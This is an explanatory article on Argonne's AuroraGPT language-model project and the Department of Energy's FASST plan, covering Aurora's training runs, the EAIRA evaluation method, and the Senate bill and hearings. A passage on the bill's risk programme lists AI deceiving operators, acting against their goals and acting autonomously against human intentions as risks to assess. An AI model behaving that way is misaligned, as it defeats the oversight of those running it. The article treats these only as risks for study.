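# AuroraGPT and the US Department of Energy's FASST plan for frontier AI

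## What AuroraGPT and FASST were

AuroraGPT is a project at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to train and test a series of language models for science on US government supercomputers. FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology) was a much larger plan, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced in May 2024. Under FASST, DOE's national laboratories would have built frontier AI models, meaning models near the limit of current AI capabilities, and the data, computers and tests they need. The two efforts grew out of the same workshops and shared a leading advocate, and AuroraGPT tried out on a small scale what FASST proposed. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme that took over many of FASST's aims.

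### The department, the laboratory and the supercomputer

DOE's mission covers "energy, environmental, and nuclear challenges", according to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). The department's history goes back to the Manhattan Project. One branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Another, the Office of Science, pays for particle accelerators, supercomputers and other large research facilities. Much of DOE's work happens at 17 national laboratories, including Argonne. Contractors run most of them on DOE's behalf.

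Rick Stevens had a role in both AuroraGPT and FASST. He has worked at Argonne since 1982 and heads its computing, environment and life sciences directorate, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Rick L Stevens*. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's project description, *AuroraGPT*, lists him as principal investigator and the computer scientist Ian Foster as co-investigator, and describes the work as a "pilot project". Stevens was also one of the architects of FASST, according to *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), an article from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service.

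AuroraGPT takes its name from Aurora, the supercomputer that Argonne developed with Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Aurora has 63,744 graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. Argonne first expected the machine in 2018, but it arrived years late because Intel dropped the processor line the design depended on and then fell behind with a new manufacturing process, as Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* recounts. Installation finished in June 2023, the machine reached its intended speed in May 2024, and Argonne opened it to researchers worldwide in January 2025. Nearly all the planning described below took place before then.

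### Foundation models, tokens and AI exaflops

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means feeding it text in small units called tokens, often pieces of words, and adjusting the parameters until it predicts the next token well. Scientific data can also be turned into tokens, and the FASST planners counted climate records and accelerator measurements as tokens. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Foundation models appealed to DOE for economic reasons, because one expensive training run could serve hundreds of research groups.

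Supercomputer speed is measured in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but a machine's speed depends on how precise each calculation has to be. Physics simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, and at that precision Aurora reaches slightly more than one exaflop. AI training can use much less precise numbers, and Aurora reaches 11.6 exaflops on a mixed-precision benchmark. In a slide that Foster (2024) used in *AuroraGPT*, Stevens multiplied the 16-bit speed of each chip section by the number of sections to get about 22.9 exaflops. FASST's planners set their targets in low-precision "AI exaflops" (AI EF) without specifying the precision, but Stevens equated ten times the existing capacity with 200 AI EF, which makes one Aurora equivalent to roughly 20 AI EF.

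A rule of thumb ties these quantities together. Training takes about six calculations per token per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ calculations.

Stevens and Foster assumed that training would run at about 40 per cent of Aurora's 16-bit speed, or roughly 9 exaflops. At that rate, training would take up the entire machine for a little under four months.

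### From workshops to a plan, 2019 to 2023

The idea that DOE should build such models came from its laboratories. They held seven workshops in 2019 and 2022, and Stevens later put the number of researchers who took part at more than 1,300. The 2019 meetings produced a survey of possible uses of machine learning in 16 areas. By 2022 the organizers had regrouped the subject around six methods, which Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, set out in May 2023:

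- surrogate models, which imitate slow simulations at far higher speed
- foundation models for scientific knowledge
- inverse design, which starts from a desired property and searches for a material that has it
- prediction and control of complex systems such as reactors and power grids
- robotic laboratories
- AI for programming

In 2019, Carter and colleagues wrote, it had seemed that DOE would gain a great deal if individual groups took up AI as they saw fit. Large language models changed their minds, because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had needed months on an exascale-class machine, which no single research group could match. They therefore proposed campaigns of hundreds of people each, modelled on the project that had prepared DOE's software for exascale computers. They argued that companies would not do this work for DOE, because market incentives and commercial data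 differ from DOE's. They also expected the new models to need far more extensive evaluation than the simulations DOE was used to checking.

The report included a forecast that by late 2023 Aurora and Frontier, the exascale machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would together have nearly five times the capacity of OpenAI's system, but Aurora was not ready by then. The report is also advocacy, and all six members of its programme committee held senior posts at laboratories that stood to run the campaigns. The workshops are good evidence of what laboratory scientists wanted, but weaker evidence that the government had to build the models itself.

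### The executive order

Official backing followed on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. He gave the Secretary of Energy 180 days to develop tools for building foundation models useful to science, to expand partnerships that would use DOE's computers to build such models, and to set up an office to coordinate AI across the 17 laboratories (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary also had 270 days to draw up and begin a plan for tools that would test, at a minimum, whether AI systems could produce outputs that pose nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats.

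Stevens told a DOE advisory committee in May 2024 that the order gave the department a mandate for FASST's objectives. That reading is generous, because the order's clauses on tools and partnerships don't commit DOE to training frontier models of its own. The order also brought no new money, since only Congress can pass appropriations, the laws that give agencies funds to spend. FYI reported that Stevens conceded DOE could act on the mandate only with the appropriations it already had. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), so the mandate lasted less than fifteen months.

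### When AuroraGPT began

Argonne National Laboratory dates the start of AuroraGPT to March 2024 and traces the project to the 2022 workshops, but news of a giant Argonne model had been circulating for almost a year by then. Mujtaba's *Intel Announces Aurora genAI, Generative AI Model With 1 Trillion Parameters* reprinted a May 2023 press release in which Argonne, Intel and HPE "announced plans" for a series of scientific models with up to a trillion parameters. In November 2023, the headline of Afifi-Sabet's *The GPT to rule them all* stated that training had "just begun".

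Only a hardware test had actually run. Intel said that 64 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) were enough to handle a trillion-parameter model, and that Argonne ran four copies side by side on 256 nodes. Such a test shows that a model of that size fits on the hardware and that the software works, but it does not produce a trained model. Afifi-Sabet's own article mentions that the work was still at the stage of 64-node tests. Stevens was more careful in *NOV 10* (2023), the announcement of an international group called the Trillion Parameter Consortium, and said only that teams were "beginning to develop" frontier models for science.

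The plan and the first tests therefore date from 2023, and the organized project, with its eight working groups, from March 2024. In slides from that month, Foster presented AuroraGPT as a series of models with 7, 70, 200 and finally 1,000 billion parameters. The largest was the trillion-parameter model of the headlines. Thakur (2025) explained in *AuroraGPT* that the money came from Argonne's internal research fund. It did not come from FASST, which DOE had not yet announced.

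### FASST as DOE announced it

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk presented FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that the work would focus on problems that companies would not or could not invest in.

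A roadmap followed on 16 July. DOE now aimed to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", in the words of the U.S. Department of Energy's *A New Frontier to Solidify Domestic Leadership with Safe, Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and to put them at the service of the 40,000 scientists at its laboratories. The week before, two senators had introduced a bill to authorize the programme, at $2.4 billion a year for five years. The roadmap had four pillars, as MeriTalk summarized it:

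- **AI-ready data.** DOE's facilities generate enormous quantities of measurements and simulation output, most of it in no state for training. Staff would have to collect, clean and convert it.
- **Computing infrastructure and platforms.** DOE would build energy-efficient supercomputers for AI. Stevens warned that training the FASST models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale machines and leave nothing for other research.
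- **Safe, secure and trustworthy models and systems.** These were the foundation models themselves, along with the work of finding out whether scientists can rely on them.
- **Applications.** Laboratory teams would adapt the models to particular jobs, such as running automated experiments or designing materials.

Evaluation belongs mainly to the models pillar. DOE hoped to learn how large AI systems behave as well as to build them, and the NNSA was already red-teaming models (deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour). In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, the slides for the May talk to the advisory committee, Stevens writes that trustworthy models must obey the laws of physics where required, give reproducible results and resist attempts to extract restricted information. Stevens treats it as an open question how to measure a model's scientific knowledge comprehensively,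 or its ability to combine findings from different fields. The slides set yearly targets for models, computers and users, but none for evaluation.

### Two families of models

The slides divide the proposed models into an open science family and a national security family. Engineers would train both on general text, code and scientific data, then tune them for particular tasks. The open science models would serve research in fields such as biology, climate and materials. The national security models would serve the NNSA's side of the department. Fu's argument about private investment is strongest for these models, because DOE holds classified data that an ordinary commercial developer cannot use. But Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that keeping all such models at DOE could offer adversaries "a single point of attack" for stealing classified information.

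Foster had shown the open science half of this diagram in March 2024 as a picture of AuroraGPT's goal, with the same lists of data sources and tasks. Stevens's version in May added the national security model and the FASST name. Its wording was also a little firmer. Foster's slide used "we hypothesize" for the claim that powerful foundation models could drive many scientific uses, while Stevens's used "likely" and included a caution against thinking only of foundation models.

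Stevens also gave eleven examples of narrower models, one for each broad area of DOE's work, including particle physics, the power grid, nuclear security and carbon management. One of the eleven would read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and coordinate the others.

### The targets in Stevens's sketch

The FASST figures below come from the same slides. Stevens called the proposal a "sketch of a plan", and DOE repeated none of them in its July announcement. The years are federal fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

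| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Domain models | Applications | AI EF | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The hubs would deploy the models and support their users. The plan would add computing power equal to about one Aurora in its first year and about fifty in its last.

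The data goal was 1,000 trillion tokens over five years. Stevens put GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 at roughly 15 trillion each, and AuroraGPT's developers were aiming for about 2 trillion per model. Stevens split the total among fifteen fields, with 100 trillion each for accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and reactors and only 3 trillion for computer science. The shares add up to exactly 1,000 trillion and the slide's heading ends in a question mark, so they look more like a first allocation than a count of usable data. Stevens considered data the most likely bottleneck because a delay in getting the tokens would delay everything else.

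The data and computing targets are at least consistent with each other. By the six-calculations rule, training a trillion-parameter model on all 1,000 trillion tokens would take Aurora about twenty years. With 1,000 AI EF at the same 40 per cent efficiency, it would take about six months.

Staffing is harder to judge. Stevens estimated that FASST would need about 2,000 more people, with around 100 to develop and evaluate each model, but another slide lists the 327 people behind Llama 3. The number of users was also unsettled. The table stops at 20,000, but according to FYI, Stevens spoke in the talk of capacity for "something like 200,000" researchers a day.

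Stevens also wanted application teams to start at once with openly available models and switch when better ones appeared. This was practical, but it meant that much of the fourth pillar could go ahead without a DOE foundation model. The case for training new models then depended on what DOE's own data would add.

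## AuroraGPT as a prototype, and the case built on it

AuroraGPT could have helped FASST by letting Argonne practise the work on a small scale, or by producing models good enough to justify paying for larger ones. When DOE announced FASST, AuroraGPT was two months old and had no results, so it could not have provided that justification. In the slides for the May 2024 talk, Stevens named AuroraGPT only once, as an example of the organizational effort behind a single foundation model.

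The rehearsal claim is better supported. Argonne's project description presents AuroraGPT as a way to develop methods for the general-purpose scientific models "envisioned by the DOE FASST initiative". In the summary of an August 2024 talk, Thakur said the goal was to build the infrastructure and expertise to train, evaluate and deploy such models. By that standard, AuroraGPT could succeed even if it never produced a model that scientists preferred to ChatGPT.

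### From raw papers to a working service

Stevens's slide lists eight working groups. Stevens leads the planning group, and another group handles communication. The other six cover the stages of a model's development, from handling raw text to serving users.

The data group prepared the training material. Thakur listed about 100 million scientific papers to collect, along with general web text and exabytes of scientific data. Many papers exist only as PDFs, and some are much harder to convert to text than others, so the group wrote a tool that estimates each document's difficulty and picks a converter that uses more or less computing power to match. Another tool finds duplicates among hundreds of millions of documents, since models tend to memorize passages they meet repeatedly. Measurements were harder to prepare than papers. The group used language models to turn database records into short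 narratives, because filling in a fixed template gave thousands of near-identical passages, but the models tended to skip fields unless instructed to consider every one.

The training group adapted existing software to Aurora's Intel chips. Before a run can start, the software must index where each batch of text sits in the files. This originally took about an hour for 2 trillion tokens, and the group cut it to two minutes by spreading the job across many processors. The evaluation group tests models. The post-training group uses example conversations and human preferences to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Thakur noted a shortage of scientific conversations to train on.

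The inference group runs finished models for users. By September 2025 its service had handled 8.7 million requests and offered about 30 models, including four from AuroraGPT. Most of the others were open models from companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba. In May 2026 Argonne launched an inference service for researchers across the national laboratories (Nextgov, *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*, 2026). The distribution group deals with licences and the release of models and data.

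Argonne's internal funding for the project came from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, money that each laboratory can spend on research it chooses. Some of the computer time came from INCITE, a DOE programme that awards time on the department's largest machines.

### The models Argonne trained

Foster's March 2024 plan ended with a trillion-parameter model. The later project description gives a range of 8 billion to "400 billion or more" parameters. The models Argonne has finished are much smaller.

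The first was AuroraGPT-7B, with 7 billion parameters. According to Argonne's case study, the team took the design of Meta's Llama 3, resized its inner layers to suit Aurora's hardware, dealt with instabilities in the early runs and then trained the model on 2 trillion tokens. The run used 64 nodes, or 0.6 per cent of the machine, according to Foreman's December 2025 slides. Three of the AuroraGPT models on the inference service have labels that look like dates in January and February 2025, so the base model was probably complete by then.

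The next model was smaller, with just under 2 billion parameters, but had far more training. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 7.77 trillion tokens. In early 2026 the team moved to newer training software, repeated the 2-billion-parameter run to check that nothing had changed, and started on larger models. The table shows the project's status in August 2026, as reported in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), with the 7-billion-parameter model added. The calculations column applies the six-calculations rule.

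| Parameters | Aurora nodes | Tokens processed | Calculations | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Finished |
| 2 billion (old software) | 256 | 7.77 trillion | 9.3 × 10²² | Finished |
| 2 billion (new software) | 256 | 4.67 trillion | 5.6 × 10²² | Finished |
| 20 billion | 512 | 605 billion | 7.3 × 10²² | 13% done |
| 20 billion | 256 | 159 billion | 1.9 × 10²² | 3% done |
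| 80 billion | 512 | Almost none | Negligible | Failed within 14 steps |

At 80 billion parameters, the team tried several optimizers, the procedures for adjusting the parameters after each training step. Three of them failed, at steps 5, 9 and 14, when the adjustments became infinite. Foreman attributes the failures to the limited range of 16-bit arithmetic in a model that wide, and lists a gentler start and a cap on the adjustments as the fix.

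Some failures were harder to notice. In one series of runs, the error on the training text fell as expected, but scores on a test of school-level science questions stayed at chance for more than 17,000 steps. The team had stored certain parameters in a 16-bit format with a starting value of 1. Numbers near 1 are about 0.0078 apart in that format, and each adjustment was about 0.000016, so the computer rounded every adjustment away. After the team switched to 32-bit storage, a 20-billion-parameter model's score on the same test rose from 27 to 44 per cent within 800 steps. Foreman and colleagues concluded that regular testing is the only reliable way to tell whether a model is learning.

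Hardware failures also killed at least five production jobs in two weeks. The team now reserves 522 nodes for a 512-node run so software can swap in a spare when a node fails.

AuroraGPT also revealed a more awkward problem with how supercomputing centres allocate time. INCITE favours jobs that use at least a fifth of the machine, which on Aurora means about 2,000 nodes. The simplest way to use more nodes is to process more text in each training step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text hardly speeds up learning and makes training less stable. Foreman says that 2,000 nodes is past that point, and that the solution is to split the model itself across nodes. FASST would have met this problem on any machine with similar rules, so it was useful to discover it in a prototype.

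### How far this was from frontier scale

Stevens's slides offer a yardstick for frontier training: 10 exaflops for 100 days. That comes to

10 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ calculations,

a little below the 10²⁶ at which the 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold. By the six-calculations rule, it is enough to train a trillion parameters on some 14 trillion tokens. AuroraGPT-7B needed

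6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² calculations,

or about a thousandth as much. All the runs in the table add up to about 3.2 × 10²³, still less than half of one per cent of Stevens's yardstick.

Developers use small runs to predict how a larger model's error will fall, and Stevens calls such predictions "quite good" in his slides. But small runs can't reveal a fault that appears only at a larger size, and the 80-billion-parameter failure seems to have been one of those.

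Intel's engineers have gone further on the same hardware. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a 220-billion-parameter model, though on only 100 billion tokens. The model uses about 10 billion of its parameters for any one token. When they went from 32 nodes to 1,024, about a tenth of Aurora, they kept roughly 90 per cent of the efficiency. This makes it less likely that the chips themselves held AuroraGPT back, but neither group has reported a full frontier-scale run on the machine.

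The scale gap matters less than the choice of data. Stevens said in January 2025 that AuroraGPT would "distill knowledge across many domains", according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025). One of the project's goals was to measure what scientific papers and structured datasets add to ordinary web text. Yet the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 7.77 trillion tokens from public collections that the Allen Institute for AI and Nvidia had put together, and Foreman and colleagues used the same data when they changed software. These runs tested whether Argonne could train a language model, but not whether DOE's own data would make a better one, which was the question FASST most needed answered.

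### EAIRA, the evaluation method

The evaluation group developed a method, useful beyond AuroraGPT, for judging whether a language model is a good research assistant. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which combines four kinds of test, ranging from quick and shallow to slow and realistic.

Multiple-choice questions test a model's knowledge. For astronomy, the group had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 4,425 questions from 885 review articles, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 85 per cent. For a wider benchmark, 140 experts took part in sessions to write and check questions in five sciences. Of the first 317 questions they reviewed, 254 passed. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 20 per cent of those right, the same as guessing among five options, and the 70-billion version got 26 per cent. The questions themselves call for some caution,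 because when a question had several reviewers, they agreed on whether to accept it only 61 per cent of the time.

Open-ended problems are more demanding. One set contains 80 research programming problems, of which the best models solved 7.7 per cent outright. In another, materials scientists gave GPT-4o's answers about a technique for growing thin films an average of 3.7 out of 5, but found at least five cases where the model had made things up.

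Cappello and colleagues describe lab-style experiments, in which an expert works through a real research problem with several models and grades each step against a human researcher. One problem, which a prizewinning 2024 paper had recently solved, was how to save the state of a training run without slowing it down. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the paper's central insight, and OpenAI's later o1-preview needed one. These experiments are informative but take two researchers five to six hours of work on a specific task.

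Field-style experiments provide numbers instead of that detail. On 1 November 2024, Argonne researchers held 180 conversations with o1-preview about problems they had brought to the session. Afterwards, 82 per cent rated such models as very important or critical to their team's success, 59 per cent reported a noticeable or significant gain in productivity, and 51 per cent compared the model to a PhD student or postdoc. Only 21 per cent thought its solutions notably novel. These are volunteers' opinions after a single session, with no measure of how they would have done without the model.

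A much larger event followed in February 2025, when about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 2,800 problems. Thakur's slides also list a comparison with AuroraGPT as a purpose of the evaluation work, but the experiments in *EAIRA* cover only company and open models. The 82 per cent figure is therefore evidence of demand for an OpenAI model. It supports giving DOE's scientists access to strong AI, which DOE could also buy.

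### Would companies do the work?

Stevens's case for FASST rested heavily on the claim that the private sector "is not going to do the lifting for science", as FYI quoted Stevens telling the advisory committee. Companies were interested, Stevens said, but couldn't afford to train their consumer models on the enormous amounts of data that DOE generates.

This was too sweeping even in May 2024. Stevens's own slides included MatterGen, a Microsoft model for designing materials. At the 2025 event, a Brookhaven researcher used OpenAI's o3-mini-high to derive an equation for a previously unsolved physics problem, although the model made quite a few errors. By October 2026, company models could carry out longer pieces of research. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific discovery, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved a campaign on nucleases, enzymes that cut DNA or RNA,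 in all three attempts, and one on biosensors in two out of three. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched it on the nucleases but never resolved the biosensor campaign. Qwen3.8 27B, an open model larger than any that AuroraGPT has finished, failed all three nuclease attempts.

A narrower version of Stevens's claim holds up better. General models can do impressive science without being trained on DOE's accelerator records, let alone its classified data, and companies have had little reason to prepare such material for training. But DOE could prepare the data without training a frontier model itself. In July 2026 it announced a roughly similar arrangement for an open scientific model. Arcee AI would train the model and secure the computing power, and the laboratories would supply materials and tests (Arcee AI, 2026).

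Glenn Lockwood had argued for something similar in November 2024, in a public reply to DOE's request for comments on FASST. He had left a DOE laboratory and worked at Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in the answer, but he was writing in a personal capacity. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, he complained that DOE's experts used "foundation model" for two very different things. In talks, they promised models with a trillion parameters, then cited successes with scientific models of a few billion, some of which take only hours to train. He argued that DOE had to decide which kind it wanted.

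Lockwood thought the Department of Energy was too late if it wanted to train giant models. Meta had trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 54 days on an exascale-class machine. The same job would take all of Frontier three to six months, and a trillion-parameter model would take at least twice as long. Lockwood also held that a large general model beats a smaller one tuned for a particular field, which would weaken the case for many of the domain models on FASST's list.

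That last point doesn't always hold, because a small specialist model can catch up with a much larger general one, at least for a while. In *AstroMLab 3* (2024), researchers continued training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on astronomy texts, using 184 of Frontier's nodes, and it reached GPT-4o's level in that field. This is odd support for FASST, however, because the researchers started with a company's model. Lockwood suggested a similar approach, using industry's frontier models to generate training data, combining it with DOE's expertise and training small models on DOE's machines.

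### DOE's data, computers and staff

Stevens also argued that DOE was better placed to lead than any other agency because it had the most capable scientific computers, the largest scientific workforce in the free world and more scientific data than anyone else.

The data is the strongest of these assets, and Lockwood agreed. DOE's advantage in computers was already slipping. Lockwood pointed out that four customers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, each buying more than DOE's programmes could match. DOE could therefore no longer steer the design of AI chips as it had once steered that of supercomputers. It was also slower than industry, as Oak Ridge took four years to get from its previous flagship machine to Frontier, while Microsoft made a comparable jump in less than two.

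The laboratories have thousands of physicists and chemists who can tell whether a model's answer is right, and EAIRA depended on them. Training models takes other skills, and Stevens's own hiring estimate suggests that the existing workforce was not enough. Lockwood doubted that laboratory careers, which reward papers and grants, would suit engineers whose job is to ship something that works.

### Independent expertise and foreign rivals

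Another of Stevens's reasons was that the government can't regulate AI well if everything it knows comes from the companies it regulates. DOE could be a "trusted neutral party". This argument has some merit, because an evaluator that trains its own models knows their standing instructions and can look inside them. When Cappello and colleagues tested OpenAI's models through Argonne's own connection, they had to write a substitute for the standing instructions, which OpenAI did not publish. They also couldn't look inside the models to measure how certain an answer was.

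It doesn't follow that those models have to be frontier models. Evaluators can also inspect open models such as Llama, and much of the expertise they need is in the subject being tested rather than in training models. The EAIRA group, for instance, worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to build a test of whether models know chemistry relevant to explosives. On a small sample of molecular design questions, GPT-4o got 40 per cent right and o1 got all of them right. A regulator would want that sort of warning, and it came from testing OpenAI's models. DOE's neutrality is also open to question if it builds models itself and works closely with the companies. OpenAI staff attended the 2025 event, and one of its stated aims was to help OpenAI and Anthropic improve their products.

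Stevens's remaining argument was that rivals, including China, Russia and what Stevens called "semi-aligned petrostates", were investing in AI while the US government was underinvesting in it outside defence and commerce. Stevens gave little detail about what the rivals were building, and said of the petrostates that "we can't figure out exactly what they're doing". Such competition may well be a reason for the government to spend more on AI for science, but it doesn't settle who should train the models. Stevens accepted that American companies led the world in commercial AI. If the priority is to move faster than rivals, that lead is an argument for building on the companies' models, and a new federal programme would have to show that it could keep up.

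## The bills, the hearings and the 2025 budget

DOE needed two kinds of law from Congress to build FASST at the size Stevens had sketched. An authorization creates a programme, sets its duties and may cap its spending. An appropriation provides the money, normally one year at a time. Congress often authorizes a programme and then gives it much less than the cap, or nothing. Congress can also fund work without a new authorization if an agency already has the legal power to do it. DOE had some of that power for AI because a 2021 defence law had set up an AI research programme there.

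Press accounts that call FASST a "$12 billion" programme blur the difference between authorizing money and appropriating it. The figure comes from a Senate bill that would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. The bill never became law, and even if it had, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. For comparison, DOE's entire Office of Science received about $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024.

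### The first hearings

The Senate energy committee discussed DOE's role in AI on 7 September 2023. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the committee's chairman, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, believed that DOE's supercomputers and experience with huge datasets gave it a "natural leadership" role in AI. Manchin wanted to build on what DOE already had instead of creating duplicate programmes at other agencies. Deputy Secretary Turk told the committee that DOE was proposing an initiative called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology, based partly on the laboratories' 2023 report. DOE formally announced the plan eight months later, in May 2024.

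At the same hearing, Stevens asked for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project but did not name a sum. The leading AI groups each had about 1,000 people working on a small number of models, and took a year or two to produce a major system. In *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), he expected the national laboratories to become a primary developer of models for science and national security. He also imagined a network of AI research clusters, run as partnerships with universities and companies.

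He advised researchers to use commercial AI as much as possible where it was the best tool, but gave three reasons for DOE to train its own models. First, he said companies would never train their models deeply on DOE's data, which he estimated contained thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had seen. Second, scientists needed to know what a model had learned from before they trusted it with a life-critical system. Third, DOE needed the most powerful models inside secure facilities, both for classified work and to study the risks of other developers' systems. The third is a better reason to have such models than to train them, since a company can install a finished model on a secure network.

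Stevens did not mention AuroraGPT, although Argonne and Intel had announced plans for a trillion-parameter science model that May. He came closest when he told the senators that "a single foundational science model" could serve hundreds or thousands of applications. He was describing the economics of such a model and had no results from one.

Two House science subcommittees then held a joint hearing on 6 February 2024 on federal agencies and AI in scientific discovery. The laboratories' witness was Georgia Tourassi, who ran computing at Oak Ridge, which houses the Frontier supercomputer (Tourassi (2024), in *Testimony of Dr. Georgia Tourassi*). The Software & Information Industry Association later cited her testimony and the 2023 laboratory report in its comments on FASST (SIIA (2024)).

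### The Department of Energy AI Act

Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced a bill to authorize FASST on 10 July 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), S. 4664, would have given DOE 180 days to set up a centralized AI programme. The programme's four components matched the pillars of the roadmap that DOE published six days later. For the models component, DOE would have had three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and for national security.

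The bill gave more detail about money than DOE's roadmap did. At least eight laboratories' centres would each get $30 million or more a year for five to seven years, after a competition, with the possibility of a five-year renewal. At least a tenth of all the money would go to education and training. If Congress had appropriated the full $2.4 billion, the two minimums would have taken up

8 × $30 million + 10% × $2.4 billion = $480 million

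a year. The energy secretary could have divided the remaining $1.92 billion among data, computers, models and applications with few restrictions. DOE would also have had to hire and train at least 500 new researchers, a quarter of the number that Stevens thought FASST needed.

To count as a foundation model under S. 4664, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters, far more than the 2 billion and 7 billion in the models AuroraGPT has finished. It also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it was. The drafters took this wording from the 2023 executive order, which used it to define *dual-use* foundation models, which the government wanted to monitor. S. 4664 used the same wording to describe what DOE was supposed to build for open science. Read literally, the definition would have excluded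 a large and useful model of materials or climate unless the model was also dangerous or could easily be made so.

The definition of "frontier AI" was looser. It covered leading-edge research, including models more capable than any in existence, and any model with more than a trillion parameters. The parameter threshold is easier to apply, but size is a poor guide to capability, and DOE could have met the threshold with a model that was worse than a smaller commercial one.

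The bill does not mention AuroraGPT. The two are linked indirectly, because DOE's strategic plan for the programme had to be consistent with the 2023 laboratory report, which came out of the same workshops to which Argonne traces AuroraGPT. This requirement gave the laboratories' ideas a good deal of influence over the programme, but it did not commit Congress to Argonne's project or rely on anything the project had achieved.

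### A programme for AI risks

S. 4664 also required DOE to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI systems, in consultation with the defence, homeland security and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. DOE would have started with a taxonomy, or classification, of risks relevant to its work. It had to include at least seven abilities of AI:

- generating information at a given level of classification
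- helping to produce nuclear weapons information
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security
- helping to create malware and other serious cyber threats
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security
- deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise acting against an operator's goals
- acting with little or no human intervention in ways that conflict with human intentions

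The executive order had told DOE to develop tests for weapons and infrastructure threats. Much of the Senate's list covers the same threats, in which a person uses AI to do harm. The list also includes deception and unwanted autonomy, which could make a system harmful even if its user meant well. The bill also made alignment research, defined as work to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions, part of the models component. DOE would therefore have had to study whether its own models could get out of control as well as whether outsiders could misuse them.

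It is less clear how much protection this would have provided. The bill set no deadline for the taxonomy, reserved no share of the budget for the risk programme, and did not define the level of risk that should stop DOE from releasing a model. It also gave DOE no power to make private developers submit their models for testing. The risk programme would have been part of FASST, so the department responsible for producing world-leading models within three years would also have judged whether they were safe.

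### The hearing on the bill

The committee discussed S. 4664 on 12 September 2024, together with bills on quantum computing and cybersecurity. In the transcript, published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), Manchin argued that private progress did not replace government research. He cited advanced manufacturing, nuclear security and genomics as areas without an established commercial market. He also submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. All five make chips or computers, and two of them built Aurora, so they had an interest in a programme that would buy more machines.

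Manchin argued that the country was falling behind by showing a chart on which China scored 37 per cent in AI and the United States 13. The figures were shares of high-quality research papers, though he presented them as measures of capability. Divyansh Kaushik, the security analyst who had earlier warned about concentrating classified models at DOE, testified that American companies were "undisputedly in the lead" in frontier models. He added that DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese developer, was publishing very competitive results. The chart and the testimony are stronger evidence for spending on research than for the idea that the government had to build its own frontier models to keep up.

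Helena Fu, testifying for DOE, presented FASST as a national capability that would cover everything from preparing data to running applications, including controlling the electric grid and searching for critical minerals (Fu, 2024, *Testimony of Helena Fu*). She also expected it to help the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, by giving the government an independent way to detect sudden jumps in what models can do. DOE was already negotiating an agreement with the institute, and the NNSA had been testing both open and proprietary models since before the executive order.

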